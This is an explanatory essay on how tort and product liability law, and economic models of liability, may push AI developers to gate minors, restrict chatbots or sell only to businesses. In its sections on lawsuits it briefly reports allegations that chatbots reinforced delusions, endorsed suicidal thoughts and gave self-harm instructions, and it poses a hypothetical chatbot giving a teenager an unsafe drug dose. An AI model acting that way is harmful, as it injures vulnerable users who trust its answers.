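# How the risk of being sued affects which users AI developers serve

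## What tort liability is and how it could affect who is served

Tort liability is the duty under civil law to pay for harm wrongfully caused to someone, apart from any contract. A careless driver must compensate a pedestrian he hits, and a company must compensate a family if its faulty heater burns down their house. Since 2024, injured people and their relatives have brought such claims against developers of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly over chatbots. The defendants include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters.

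Some users expose a developer to more liability risk than others. A bank that licenses a model to summarise documents and a fifteen-year-old who talks to a free app at night differ in how likely they are to be harmed, what a court would award them and what they have signed. The usual measure of this risk is the expected liability cost, which is the chance of a harm leading to a payout, multiplied by the payout and legal costs, and is usually stated per user. For example, using invented numbers, if one teenage user in a million leads to a $5 million bill, the expected cost is $5 per teenage user, which may be more than a free user brings in. The developer may then prefer not to serve those users. It is hard to establish whether developers behave this way, because lawsuits tend to coincide with new statutes, bad press and ordinary commercial reasons for preferring business clients.

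### From a wrong answer to a court award

Suppose a fifteen-year-old with a fever asks a chatbot how much paracetamol she can take. The chatbot gives a dose well above the safe limit, she takes it, and the drug damages her liver.

She could first sue for negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Her lawyers would have to show that the developer owed her a duty, did less than a reasonable developer would have done, and so caused the injury. The evidence would concern the company's conduct, including whether it tested the model on questions about doses, whether it had received earlier complaints, and what it did about them. A developer that tested carefully might win even though the answer was wrong.

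Strict product liability removes that defence. It makes a company liable for harm from a defective product without proof that the company was careless. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so it is present in every copy. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in *Raine*, a suit against OpenAI, plead a version of that test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Other courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Here that might be a chatbot that takes doses from a medical reference table or asks for the user's age and weight first.

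A well-designed product can still be defective if the seller doesn't warn users about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen. This is called failure to warn. In the girl's case, the claim would be that the developer didn't tell her on screen to check doses with a pharmacist. Warnings are cheap for the developer, but they protect only people who read them.

Under each of these theories, the fault or defect must have caused the injury. The claim would fail if the girl had swallowed the tablets before she asked, and it would be weaker if she had read the correct limit on the packet and ignored it. Causation is hardest to prove when a person's own act, or someone else's crime, comes between the chatbot and the injury. OpenAI argued that someone else's crime had done so when it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, as Law360 reported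 in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

A user's age affects nearly every step of a tort claim. Reasonable care usually requires more caution with children than with adults, and a warning that is adequate for an adult may not be for a child. Courts are also slower to blame a fifteen-year-old for trusting a wrong figure from an AI. If the AI gave the same figure to a pharmacist, the developer would probably owe nothing, because she would notice the error.

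### Why a business customer's claim is different

Now suppose a chain of pharmacies licenses the model for its online help desk, and the wrong answers cost it refunds and lost customers. Courts generally leave purely financial losses, with no injury or property damage, to contract, reasoning that the two companies could have bargained over the risk beforehand. The contract will normally cap what the developer owes, so the developer knows the most it could have to pay before it signs. The girl, by contrast, agreed at most to a page of standard terms, and courts are much less willing to let a seller use such terms to limit its liability for bodily injury.

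If the developer sells through the pharmacy and the help desk gives her the dose, she can sue the pharmacy and may also be able to sue the developer. A contract between the two companies cannot take that right from her. It can only settle which of them finally pays, often through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's legal losses. But the developer gains an intermediary that can check the answers, knows its customers and has its own assets.

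### Private suits, state suits and regulation

A tort suit is brought by the person who was hurt or by their family. State governments also sue AI developers, usually under consumer-protection statutes, and newspapers tend to report both kinds of suit as "lawsuits over chatbot harm". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general, the states' chief law officers, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed five suits on that day and the day before. Texas also sued OpenAI, over advice it called harmful and a chatbot it called addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

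The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and also that it collected children's data without proper consent. A state can usually seek penalties and court orders for such claims without proving that a particular defect injured a particular child. A developer can respond to a charge of misleading parents partly by changing what it tells them, but to reduce its exposure to defect claims, it has to change the product or who uses it.

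The categories partly overlap. A private plaintiff can add a claim under a consumer-protection statute to a tort suit, and the states' complaints against OpenAI describe the same suicides and delusions as the private complaints. The states also challenge the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI gave its app, so a state suit can push a company towards age checks just as a tort suit can.

Regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, sets duties that an agency enforces whether or not anyone has been harmed. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right said the AI Act was sufficient, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

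### Is AI software a product?

Strict liability applies to products. If a chatbot is a service, or just words, an injured user in the United States has to rely on negligence and similar claims, which are harder to prove. As of December 2026, American law had not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, and his mother sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go forward. Courts do not generally treat ideas, images or words as products, and earlier judges had refused to do so for violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But the mother also complained about the app's design: it did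 not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, had characters that imitated human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. The court held that the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

Under the ruling, the case of the girl with the fever would depend heavily on how her lawyers framed it. A claim that the dose was wrong would be about the app's words, while a claim that the app never asked her age and had no check on medical answers would be about its design. The missing age check was one of the alleged defects in *Garcia*, so a developer's lawyers could reasonably see an age gate (a rule that bars users below a set age or gives them a different product) as protection in court.

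Two other parts of the order could affect which users developers serve. The court found that Character Technologies could owe a duty of care because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. It also kept Google in the case as a possible maker of one of the app's components. The mother had alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. A developer that stops serving consumers and supplies only other companies may therefore still have to defend a lawsuit by an injured consumer.

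In *Garcia*, the judge took the mother's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, and the parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The court also said only that it was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, which left that defence available later. Trial courts elsewhere need not follow the ruling, and they had already disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a practitioners' guide, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending design-based analysis to AI systems. That describes the direction fairly, but OpenAI was still telling the Florida federal court in October 2026 that ChatGPT is not a product.

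The largest group of cases is in California, where a judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in the Superior Court in February 2026 under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The title is an administrative label and does not determine whether ChatGPT is legally a product.

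Congress could settle the point by passing the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley that would declare AI systems to be products and make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. For failure to warn, it would presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under eighteen, which would raise the cost of serving minors in particular. It would also narrow the gap between consumers and businesses, since its definition of harm includes financial injury and it would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to the companies deploying its system. It is unclear how much businesses would benefit, because the clause on who may sue names attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies. As of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still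 listed the bill only as introduced.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product and covers software that a company supplies free of charge. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive of 1985 covered only products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

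Under the new rules, an injured person still has to prove defect, damage and causation, but a court will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. When courts judge a product's safety, they are to consider the specific needs of the group the maker intends it for. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to bring more claims.

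The directive also distinguishes between consumers and businesses. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes or to data used professionally. No contract can limit what a company owes the injured person. The girl could therefore claim under the directive whatever the developer's terms said, but the pharmacy chain could not. Makers of defective components are liable too, much as in *Garcia*. National parliaments must pass their own laws for the directive to take effect, and they have until 9 December to do so. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many member states were making little progress as of June 2026.

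### What a developer can do

A developer that expects to pay for injuries can respond in several ways, and can combine them. It might also respond in any of these ways for reasons unrelated to tort suits.

| Response | What happens to the girl with the fever | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone and pay | The chatbot answers as before, and the developer or its insurer pays for injuries | Growth is worth more than the awards |
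| Invest in safety | The chatbot takes doses from a medical reference | Accurate answers sell |
| Offer a restricted version | It helps with homework and declines medical questions | A regulator or an app store demands it |
| Gate by age | The app turns her away | A statute requires it |
| Sell only to businesses | She meets the model through a pharmacy or a school, if at all | Businesses pay more |
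| Leave a place | She loses access if she lives there | Local privacy law or taxes |
| Leave the market | Nobody can use the chatbot | The product was losing money |

A developer can credibly promise to serve everyone and pay for any harm only if it has the money. A judgment-proof developer, one with too few assets to pay the damages a court might award, can serve risky users cheaply because it will never pay in full for harming them. A developer that sells only to businesses can still refuse some of them, for instance by barring customers from building companion apps for teenagers. Economists call such a refusal foreclosure when the supplier keeps selling the same input to other lines of business.

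Of these responses, investment in safety most directly lowers the girl's risk while letting her keep the service. A restricted version may also do so. The age gate certainly lowers the developer's liability costs, but its effect on her depends on where she asks next.

### Telling liability from other causes

Nobody can observe whether liability caused one of these choices, because that depends on what the developer would have done if the same injuries had happened, with the same headlines and regulators, but the injured people had no right to sue.

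The closest available test of whether liability drives these decisions is a change in the law that alters exposure to suits and little else. If a legislature shields one product from tort claims but not similar products, and sellers return only to the market for the shielded product, liability was probably why they had left. The timing of a company's decision is much weaker evidence. A company that introduced an age gate in late October 2026 would have done so after private suits, state suits and months of bad publicity, so the date would not show which of these led to the decision.

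Which users a company gives up can also help explain its decision. A developer that drops free users of every age is probably cutting costs. One that turns away paying sixteen-year-olds but keeps free adults is giving up revenue, so its reason must have something to do with minors. That reason could be the risk of lawsuits, but it could also be a statute or fear for the company's reputation. Internal documents could settle the question if they show someone estimating the cost of lawsuits, or an insurer making coverage conditional on the change. Public statements are less useful, because a company has more reason to talk about protecting children than about its legal bills.

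The European directive allows a test of this kind from 9 December. It increases developers' liability to injured consumers but does not change their liability for business losses. If developers then shift towards business customers in Europe, but not in countries whose law has not changed, that would suggest liability is the cause. The AI Act could also explain such a shift, since parts of it are still coming into force too. If liability increases and developers keep offering consumers the same product, that is evidence against the effect, provided the developers have enough money for a judgment to hurt them.

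## Economic models of which users a seller will serve

Since the 1970s economists have modelled how liability changes the price of a product, its safety and the number of people who buy it. Most of that work concerns buyers who pay for what they use, and nearly all of it predates chatbots. It still yields a simple condition for when a seller will serve a group. The seller's margin on each user, which is revenue minus the ordinary cost of providing the service, must exceed the expected liability cost per user plus the cost of safety measures per user. In symbols, the seller serves the group if

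m > pL + s

where m is the yearly margin per user, p is the yearly chance of a payout, L is its full cost and s is yearly safety spending per user.

*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010), a survey of the theory, also includes uncompensated harm to users among the costs. Buyers who foresee that harm pay less for the product, so the seller bears it through a lower price. A fifteen-year-old who doesn't foresee it doesn't use the chatbot any less, so the developer's margin doesn't reflect it.

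### A worked example

Suppose a developer earns a margin of $20 a year on each user under eighteen. Each year, two in every million of these users suffer injuries that lead to payouts. A safety programme, such as better detection of distress with staff to follow it up, would halve that rate and cost $8 million a year, regardless of how many minors use the service.

If the firm has 1 million minors and a payout costs $5 million, it expects to pay $10 per minor in claims. The $8 million programme would reduce claims to $5 per minor but add $8 per minor in programme costs, for a total of $13, so the firm serves minors without it. If a payout costs $15 million, the firm expects to pay $30 per minor without the programme and $23 with it. Both exceed its margin, so it stops serving minors. At the same payout, a firm with 4 million minors would pay only $2 per minor for the programme. This brings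 its total cost to $17 per minor, so it buys the programme and keeps serving them.

| Cost of one payout | Cost per minor without the programme | With it, 1 million minors | With it, 4 million minors | Smaller firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $10 | $13 | $7 | Serves, no programme | Serves with programme |
| $10 million | $20 | $18 | $12 | Serves with programme | Serves with programme |
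| $15 million | $30 | $23 | $17 | Withdraws | Serves with programme |
| $20 million | $40 | $28 | $22 | Withdraws | Withdraws |

The smaller firm buys the programme only when a payout costs between $8 million and $12 million. Below $8 million, the programme costs more than it saves. Above $12 million, serving each minor costs more than $20 even with the programme. For the larger firm, the range is $2 million to $18 million. Rising liability can therefore leave safety spending unchanged at first, then increase it, and then end it when the firm stops serving minors. Evidence that lawsuits made one industry safer is therefore consistent with evidence that they drove sellers out of another.

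Averages also understate the pressure on a small firm. The smaller firm faces two payouts a year on average, but if injuries occur independently, it will face five or more in about one year in twenty. At $15 million each, those payouts would total at least $75 million, against a yearly margin of $20 million. A cautious owner or insurer may therefore want to leave well before the average cost reaches the margin. On the other hand, a sixteen-year-old may become a paying adult in two years, and a developer that counts on this will set m above what the teenager brings in today.

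### An age gate that misses a tenth of minors

A firm can't stop serving minors as completely as the table implies, because some minors will always get into a service that is open to adults. Suppose the smaller firm, facing $15 million payouts, introduces an age gate that blocks nine minors in ten. The other 100,000 still get in. If each brings in the same margin and carries the same risk as before, the firm earns $2 million from them and expects to pay out $3 million. It loses $1 million a year, plus the cost of the gate and the margin on any adults it turns away by mistake.

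That is still better than losing $3 million by serving every minor with the programme, or $10 million by serving them without it. But the gate removes the firm's reason to buy the programme, which would now cost $8 million and save $1.5 million. Minors who get past the gate use the adult product and face the same risk as before.

The minors who evade the gate are plausibly also the ones most at risk, since the heaviest users have the most reason to lie about their age. If their risk is three times the average for all minors, the firm expects to pay $9 million for them and loses $7 million a year, so it would do better to serve all minors with the programme.

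This result could reverse if a court treated the gate as reasonable care or held a user who lied partly to blame. If either ruling halved the expected cost of claims from minors at average risk, the firm would pay $1.5 million and earn $2 million, so the gate would be profitable if it cost less than $500,000. The value of a gate to a developer therefore depends on both how many users get past it and how courts treat them.

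### Care and activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished a potential injurer's care, or how cautiously it acts, from its activity level, or how much it acts. A driver chooses both how carefully and how far to drive. In the worked example, the safety programme is care and the number of minors served is the activity level.

The liability rule affects how many customers a seller serves. Under negligence, taxi drivers who drive carefully owe nothing for the pedestrians they still hit. Their fares don't cover the cost of those injuries, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, the drivers pay for every injury, so they raise their fares and carry fewer passengers.

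The same difference determines whether the smaller firm keeps serving minors. Suppose payouts cost $15 million and courts accept the programme as reasonable care. Under negligence, the firm buys the programme and owes nothing further, so it spends $8 per minor against a margin of $20 and keeps serving them. Under strict liability, it also pays for the injuries that the programme fails to prevent, which raises its cost to $23 per minor, so it stops. Whether courts treat a chatbot as a product could therefore determine whether some developers serve minors at all.

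In practice, strict liability and negligence differ less than they do in Shavell's model. A strictly liable seller in the model pays whenever it causes harm, but a real plaintiff must also prove a defect. When a court decides this by asking whether a reasonable alternative design existed, the test is close to asking whether the developer was careful. Negligence also becomes more like strict liability when firms can't predict what care a court will consider sufficient, a result that Daughety and Reinganum take from a 1986 model by Craswell and Calfee. Chatbot developers can't yet predict this, because courts have only begun to decide what care a distressed teenager is owed.

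Withdrawal under strict liability can be a good outcome if a service does more harm than it is worth to its users. In Shavell's model, sellers raise the price to cover the harm, so only people who value the product more than the higher price buy it. The developer of a free chatbot has no price to raise. Some of the minors in the example might value the service at $100 a year, far more than the $23 it costs to serve them safely and pay for the remaining injuries, but the developer's margin is only $20, so it excludes them along with the other minors.

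Users also choose how much to use a product, which limits what any liability rule can do. Shavell proved that no rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done gives both the right incentive to limit their activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. If the developer must pay for all harm, users have less reason to cut back, though this matters little for injuries as serious as death, which people have strong reasons to avoid whoever pays.

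### What users know about the risk

Shavell's results for sellers and their customers depend on what the customers know, which he illustrates with restaurants and food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty kitchen loses business, so liability isn't needed. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for a cleaner kitchen because diners can't tell it apart from the others, so every restaurant skimps on cleaning. If they are wrong about even the average, they also eat out too often or too seldom.

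Strict liability solves these problems by including the cost of illness in the price of the meal, so diners don't need to know the risk. Shavell notes an exception for losses that money can't compensate, such as death. Since many suits against chatbot developers concern deaths, liability can't fully make up for users' ignorance of the risks.

When buyers do know the risk, a stronger result follows, which Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, set out in order to show where it breaks down. Let q be the quantity sold, x the level of safety, c(x) the production cost per unit and h(x) the expected harm per unit. P(q) is what buyers would pay for a harmless version. If the seller is strictly liable, it receives P(q) and pays both c(x) and h(x). If it isn't liable, buyers deduct h(x) from what they will pay, and the seller pays only c(x). Under either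 rule, its profit is

[P(q) − c(x) − h(x)] × q

so it chooses the safety level that makes c(x) + h(x) as small as possible, whatever quantity it sells. A monopolist sells less than competing firms would, but its product is equally safe. It follows that judges can set liability rules without considering how competitive a market is, and competition authorities can ignore liability. Economists call this separability.

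The model in which buyers pay more for safer products fails if buyers can't observe safety. A seller with no liability then gains nothing by spending on safety, and buyers who reason correctly will expect it to spend nothing. Teenagers choosing between chatbots are close to this case, because they can compare tone and speed but can't see how often each one mishandles a conversation about suicide. A free service is even further from the model, since users who trust it more can use it more but can't pay more for it.

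Separability also depends on safety costs rising in proportion to sales, but AI developers pay much of theirs in advance, for research and testing. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, a study of insurance for advanced AI, Trout (2025) summarises work showing that when safety costs are fixed, more competition reduces each firm's sales and spending on safety research. In the worked example, when payouts cost $15 million, a single firm serving 4 million minors buys the programme and stays, but if four firms serve 1 million each, all four leave. A regulator who broke up the large firm would therefore end minors' access without changing liability law.

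The third assumption is that harm grows in proportion to use. Daughety and Reinganum replace it with cumulative harm, where each extra unit of use does more damage than the one before. Suppose total harm is the square of the hours used, so that three hours cause 9 units of harm. At that point harm is rising by 6 units per hour, and buyers who understand this and have no right to compensation reduce what they will pay for every hour by 6. The seller loses 18 in revenue over 9 units of harm, so it would rather be strictly liable. Long conversations with a chatbot may well do cumulative harm, since several lawsuits describe delusions that deepened over weeks. But the seller prefers liability for this reason only if users know what long use does to them.

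### The case against product liability

Liability would add little besides expense if unsafe sellers reliably lost business. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that this is nearly the case for many widely sold products. They credit liability with making products safer, making prices reflect risks and compensating the injured, but only to the extent that markets, regulators and insurance don't already do so. They weigh these benefits against legal costs of about a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

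Litigation costs can keep people from buying a product that is worth having. In their example, a widget costs $10 to make and causes $1 of expected harm, so anyone who values it above $11 should have one. Litigation costs the maker and the buyer 40 cents each per widget, which raises the price to $11.40 and the buyer's total cost to $11.80. Someone who values the widget at $11.50 won't buy it. If enough buyers leave, the maker withdraws the product.

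Legal costs can have the same effect on the firm with 1 million minors. By one estimate that Polinsky and Shavell cite, victims receive 46 cents of each dollar that defendants pay. If the firm had to pay only that share of each $15 million, or $6.9 million, its cost would be $13.80 per minor and it would keep serving them. It would do so without the programme, because halving the smaller bill would save only $6.90 per minor, less than the programme's cost of $8.

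A higher price helps if buyers underestimate the risk, because it stops them buying too much. Polinsky and Shavell work out when this benefit outweighs the harm from legal costs. Let H be the expected harm and λ the fraction of it that buyers overlook. Without liability, buyers ignore λH. With liability, and legal costs of H/3 for each side, the effective price is too high by (2 − λ)H/3, which is the seller's legal costs plus the legal costs the buyer expects to bear. The two errors are equal when λ is one half. Liability therefore improves buying decisions only if people think the risk is less than half or more than twice its true size.

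Polinsky and Shavell think consumers are unlikely to underestimate the risk of a well-publicised product by more than half. They may be right about adults buying cars, but it seems quite possible that a fourteen-year-old who confides in an invented character would underestimate the risk by that much. In any case, a free app has no price that could signal its risk.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is strongest for products that attract both close press attention and strong regulation, such as drugs and cars. Chatbots get the press attention, but general-purpose ones don't go through anything like the approval the US Food and Drug Administration requires for a new drug. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that courts measure harm correctly. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the possibility that courts judge unfamiliar dangers more harshly than familiar ones. If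 they do, a developer may withhold a new product even from people it would make safer.

Two law professors, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), wrote the main published reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They called Polinsky and Shavell's evidence scant and their confidence in markets and regulators inexplicable, and doubted that any body of law could meet their standard of proof. They also objected that the cost-benefit analysis left out the principle that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account. They accepted that product liability is expensive and sometimes unpredictable, but thought this called for specific reforms.

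In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied that their critics had misrepresented their position. They said they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products, and had written that whether liability was justified depended on the product. They also pointed out that Goldberg and Zipursky cited no study in which product liability had reduced accident rates, and that the two didn't discuss legal costs.

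The point about costs is a good one, because a right to redress is worth less to people who lose access to the product as a result. But the lack of a study showing that liability reduces accidents supports Polinsky and Shavell's case less than they suggest. The studies they relied on covered small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, all heavily regulated, so they are weak evidence about a product whose makers had few safety rules to follow when the injuries occurred. The principle of redress can justify making a developer pay even if the payment prevents no injuries, but it doesn't help predict how many teenagers will lose the service as a result.

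### Liability as insurance in the price

Polinsky and Shavell treat buyers as largely alike. In *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* (1987), written after American businesses had struggled to buy liability insurance, Priest examined what happens when some buyers are much riskier than others. He described liability as insurance that every buyer must purchase with the product. The seller charges everyone a premium equal to the average expected payout, so high-risk buyers get more insurance than they pay for.

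Suppose a service has 9 million adult users with an expected liability cost of $1 each and 1 million minors with an expected cost of $30 each. If everyone pays the average of $3.90, each adult pays $2.90 more than their own expected cost. If 4 million adults decide that the service isn't worth the price and leave, the average rises to $5.83, which drives out more adults. Insurers call this adverse selection, and they usually respond by charging different groups different premiums. A car insurer can ask about a driver's age and accidents, but a car maker, as Priest pointed out, sells the same car to teenagers and commuters and can hardly distinguish between them. The car maker must keep raising the price until it can no longer sell the car.

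Priest cited a survey of the 500 largest American corporations in which a quarter had removed products or services from the market because of liability. He also argued that bundled insurance takes money from the poor, because awards for lost earnings are larger for people who earn more but everyone pays the same premium. He proposed keeping liability for accidents that sellers can prevent and leaving the rest to ordinary insurance.

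Other scholars disagreed about both the cause and the remedy. *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis* concluded that no single explanation accounts for the crisis of the 1980s. In *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, Hanson and Logue defended broad liability for manufacturers. They argued that health insurers don't usually charge people more for buying dangerous products, so buyers have little reason to consider the medical bills when choosing a product. If the price includes the cost of liability, buyers take those bills into account.

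Priest's account needs two changes before it fits AI services. First, users of a free service pay no premium, so a higher liability cost can't drive adults away by raising the price. Paying subscribers, advertisers or investors bear the cost instead, or the product gets worse. Second, restrictions can affect low-risk users as a higher price would. If a developer makes its chatbot refuse medical and emotional questions from everyone because some users are minors, the low-risk users get a less useful product and may leave for the same reason as the adults in the example.

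The other change is that AI developers, like the car insurer, know far more about their users than a car maker does, because they hold account details, hours of use and conversations. But a developer with a free service or a single subscription price doesn't charge riskier users more. A seller that can identify high-risk users but can't charge them for the risk has reason to restrict or exclude them. With this change, Priest's argument implies age gates and restricted versions more than the disappearance of whole products. That seems to fit a subscription service well, but it fits a free service only if the lost margin on minors is small, which is probably true of many free services.

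Two formal models support parts of this account. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) models a seller with market power that charges one price to buyers whose risks it can't observe. Liability works like a discount for riskier buyers, because they collect damages more often. If riskier buyers get less net benefit from the product, they are the ones closest to not buying, so the seller voluntarily accepts liability to keep them. If they get more net benefit, as heavy users often do, they would buy anyway, so the seller disclaims liability. It then also spends too little on safety, because it designs the product for light users, who are closest to not buying.

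Hua and Spier give intensive Facebook users as an example of people who both benefit more from a product and face more risk from it. Heavy chatbot users are probably similar. If so, developers will pay for injuries only if the law makes them. Paying would in effect give the heaviest users a discount that the developer doesn't want to give, and the developer could respond by limiting their hours. Limiting hours goes beyond the model, in which the seller can't tell who the heavy users are.

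Competition doesn't stop firms from trying to avoid high-risk buyers. *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability* (Choi and Spier, 2010) models a market in which each competing firm lowers both its price and the damages it promises, to attract low-risk buyers and leave high-risk buyers to its rivals. Low-risk buyers prefer this deal because they seldom collect damages.

### Sellers that cannot pay

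All of these models assume the seller pays what it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considered injurers who can't pay in full. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because he can't lose more than he has. He takes too little care and takes on risky activities he would avoid if he had to pay it all.

A judgment-proof start-up can therefore keep serving users whom a richer firm would turn away. Suppose it has 1 million minors as users, faces $15 million payouts, passes its earnings on to investors and keeps only $5 million in the company. Lawsuits can cost it at most $5 million, or $5 per minor, while it earns a margin of $20 on each. It serves every minor and doesn't buy the safety programme, which costs more than the $5 million it could lose. If the better-funded firm of the same size has shut out its minors, some may move to the start-up.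 There they face twice the risk they would with a firm that had bought the programme, and their families can recover only a fraction of what a court awards.

The judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. A firm that takes reasonable care isn't liable under negligence, so even a fairly poor firm may find the care worth paying for. Under strict liability, the same spending only makes a ruinous judgment less likely. A judgment-proof firm also usually won't choose to insure itself. Someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on victims.

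Governments can require such firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that either requirement can improve decisions about risk but may also keep out poorer firms that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful otherwise. In the example, an insurer that knew the start-up's risks would charge it about what the richer firm expects to pay, so the start-up would also leave the market. The insurance requirement would protect minors from an unsafe service but might leave them without any service.

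Large companies have enough money to pay for injuries to individual users, but not necessarily for a disaster. Trout, who works at a company that underwrites AI risks, notes that insolvency caps the liability of rich firms too, and that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that firms behave accordingly. A large developer may therefore weigh the full cost of suits by teenagers' families but discount a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. It would then strictly limit a fairly small, well-documented risk and spend too little on preventing a much larger one.

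Users can also be judgment-proof. Someone who plans a shooting with a chatbot's help rarely has the money to compensate the victims, so they sue the developer, as plaintiffs did after the Florida State University shooting. Hay and Spier modelled this problem for manufacturers in general. In their model, if buyers are alike and have limited assets, the most efficient rule makes the manufacturer pay whatever part of the damages the buyer can't. The rule works less well if the people who most want the product are also the most likely to hurt others, or if some buyers are richer than others. It also gives sellers a reason to prefer customers who can pay damages themselves, and a company that licenses an AI model usually has more money than a member of the public.

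## Economic models of developers that sell to other businesses

A developer that sells only to companies can cap its liability to them by contract, but people injured by its customers' products can still sue it. In the United States, they can bring claims against any company in the product's supply chain, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out.

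The developer faces the greatest legal risk when its customer goes bankrupt. Suppose a health start-up builds a symptom checker on a licensed model, and the parents of a child with sepsis get advice from it to wait until morning. The start-up promised to cover the developer's legal losses, but it has $300,000 and the family claims $5 million. Once the start-up fails, that promise is worth very little, and the developer is the only defendant with money. Some states apply joint and several liability, under which each responsible company can be made to pay the whole award, so the developer may have to pay the start-up's share as well as its own.

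*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes a similar case involving the chemical company DuPont. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients then filed 651 suits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won every suit that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

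Selling to other businesses probably lowers an AI developer's expected liability cost, but how much depends on the customers' assets and where they operate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the provider of a defective model is hard to hold liable under product liability law. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives an example in which one company supplies the training data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth runs the service, which makes it hard to prove how much each contributed to an injury. It also argues that a customer who removes a model's safeguards should take over part of the developer's liability. Where the law charges each company only for its own share of the fault, a developer doesn't have to pay a bankrupt customer's share. In some discrimination suits, Colorado's 2026 law divides fault this way between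 developers and the companies using their systems, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

### When a supplier abandons a line of business

Galasso and Luo built a model of a supplier in DuPont's position. The supplier has developed a new input that costs nothing to produce, and no other company sells it. It sells to a risky market A, such as medical implants, and to market B, which stands for every other use and is θ times as large, with θ greater than 1. Each firm in market A wants one unit. After the cost of developing their own products, the firms' values for the input are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so at a price p a fraction 1 − p of them buy. Demand in market B is θ(1 − p).

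With no liability, the supplier earns most by charging ½ in both markets. Its profit is ¼ from A and θ/4 from B.

Now suppose each unit sold in A brings an expected liability cost of l, which includes legal fees and whatever the supplier would pay to avoid the uncertainty. The supplier's profit in A becomes (p − l)(1 − p), and the best price is (1 + l)/2. The supplier therefore passes half of the cost on to its customers, and some of them stop buying. When l reaches 1, the supplier would have to charge at least 1 to break even, and nobody buys at that price. It leaves market A and keeps B, which is foreclosure. Its total profit falls from (1 + θ)/4 to θ/4.

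Suppose a developer could license its model to 1,000 health start-ups. A year's licence is worth between nothing and $100,000 to each start-up, after subtracting the start-up's own development costs. The developer's other customers make up a market nine times as large.

| Expected liability cost per start-up | Licence price for start-ups | Start-ups served | Developer's profit from health | Developer's total profit | Start-ups' combined gain |
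|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50,000 | 500 | $25 million | $250 million | $12.5 million |
| $20,000 | $60,000 | 400 | $16 million | $241 million | $8 million |
| $50,000 | $75,000 | 250 | $6.3 million | $231.3 million | $3.1 million |
| $100,000 or more | No sale | 0 | $0 | $225 million | $0 |

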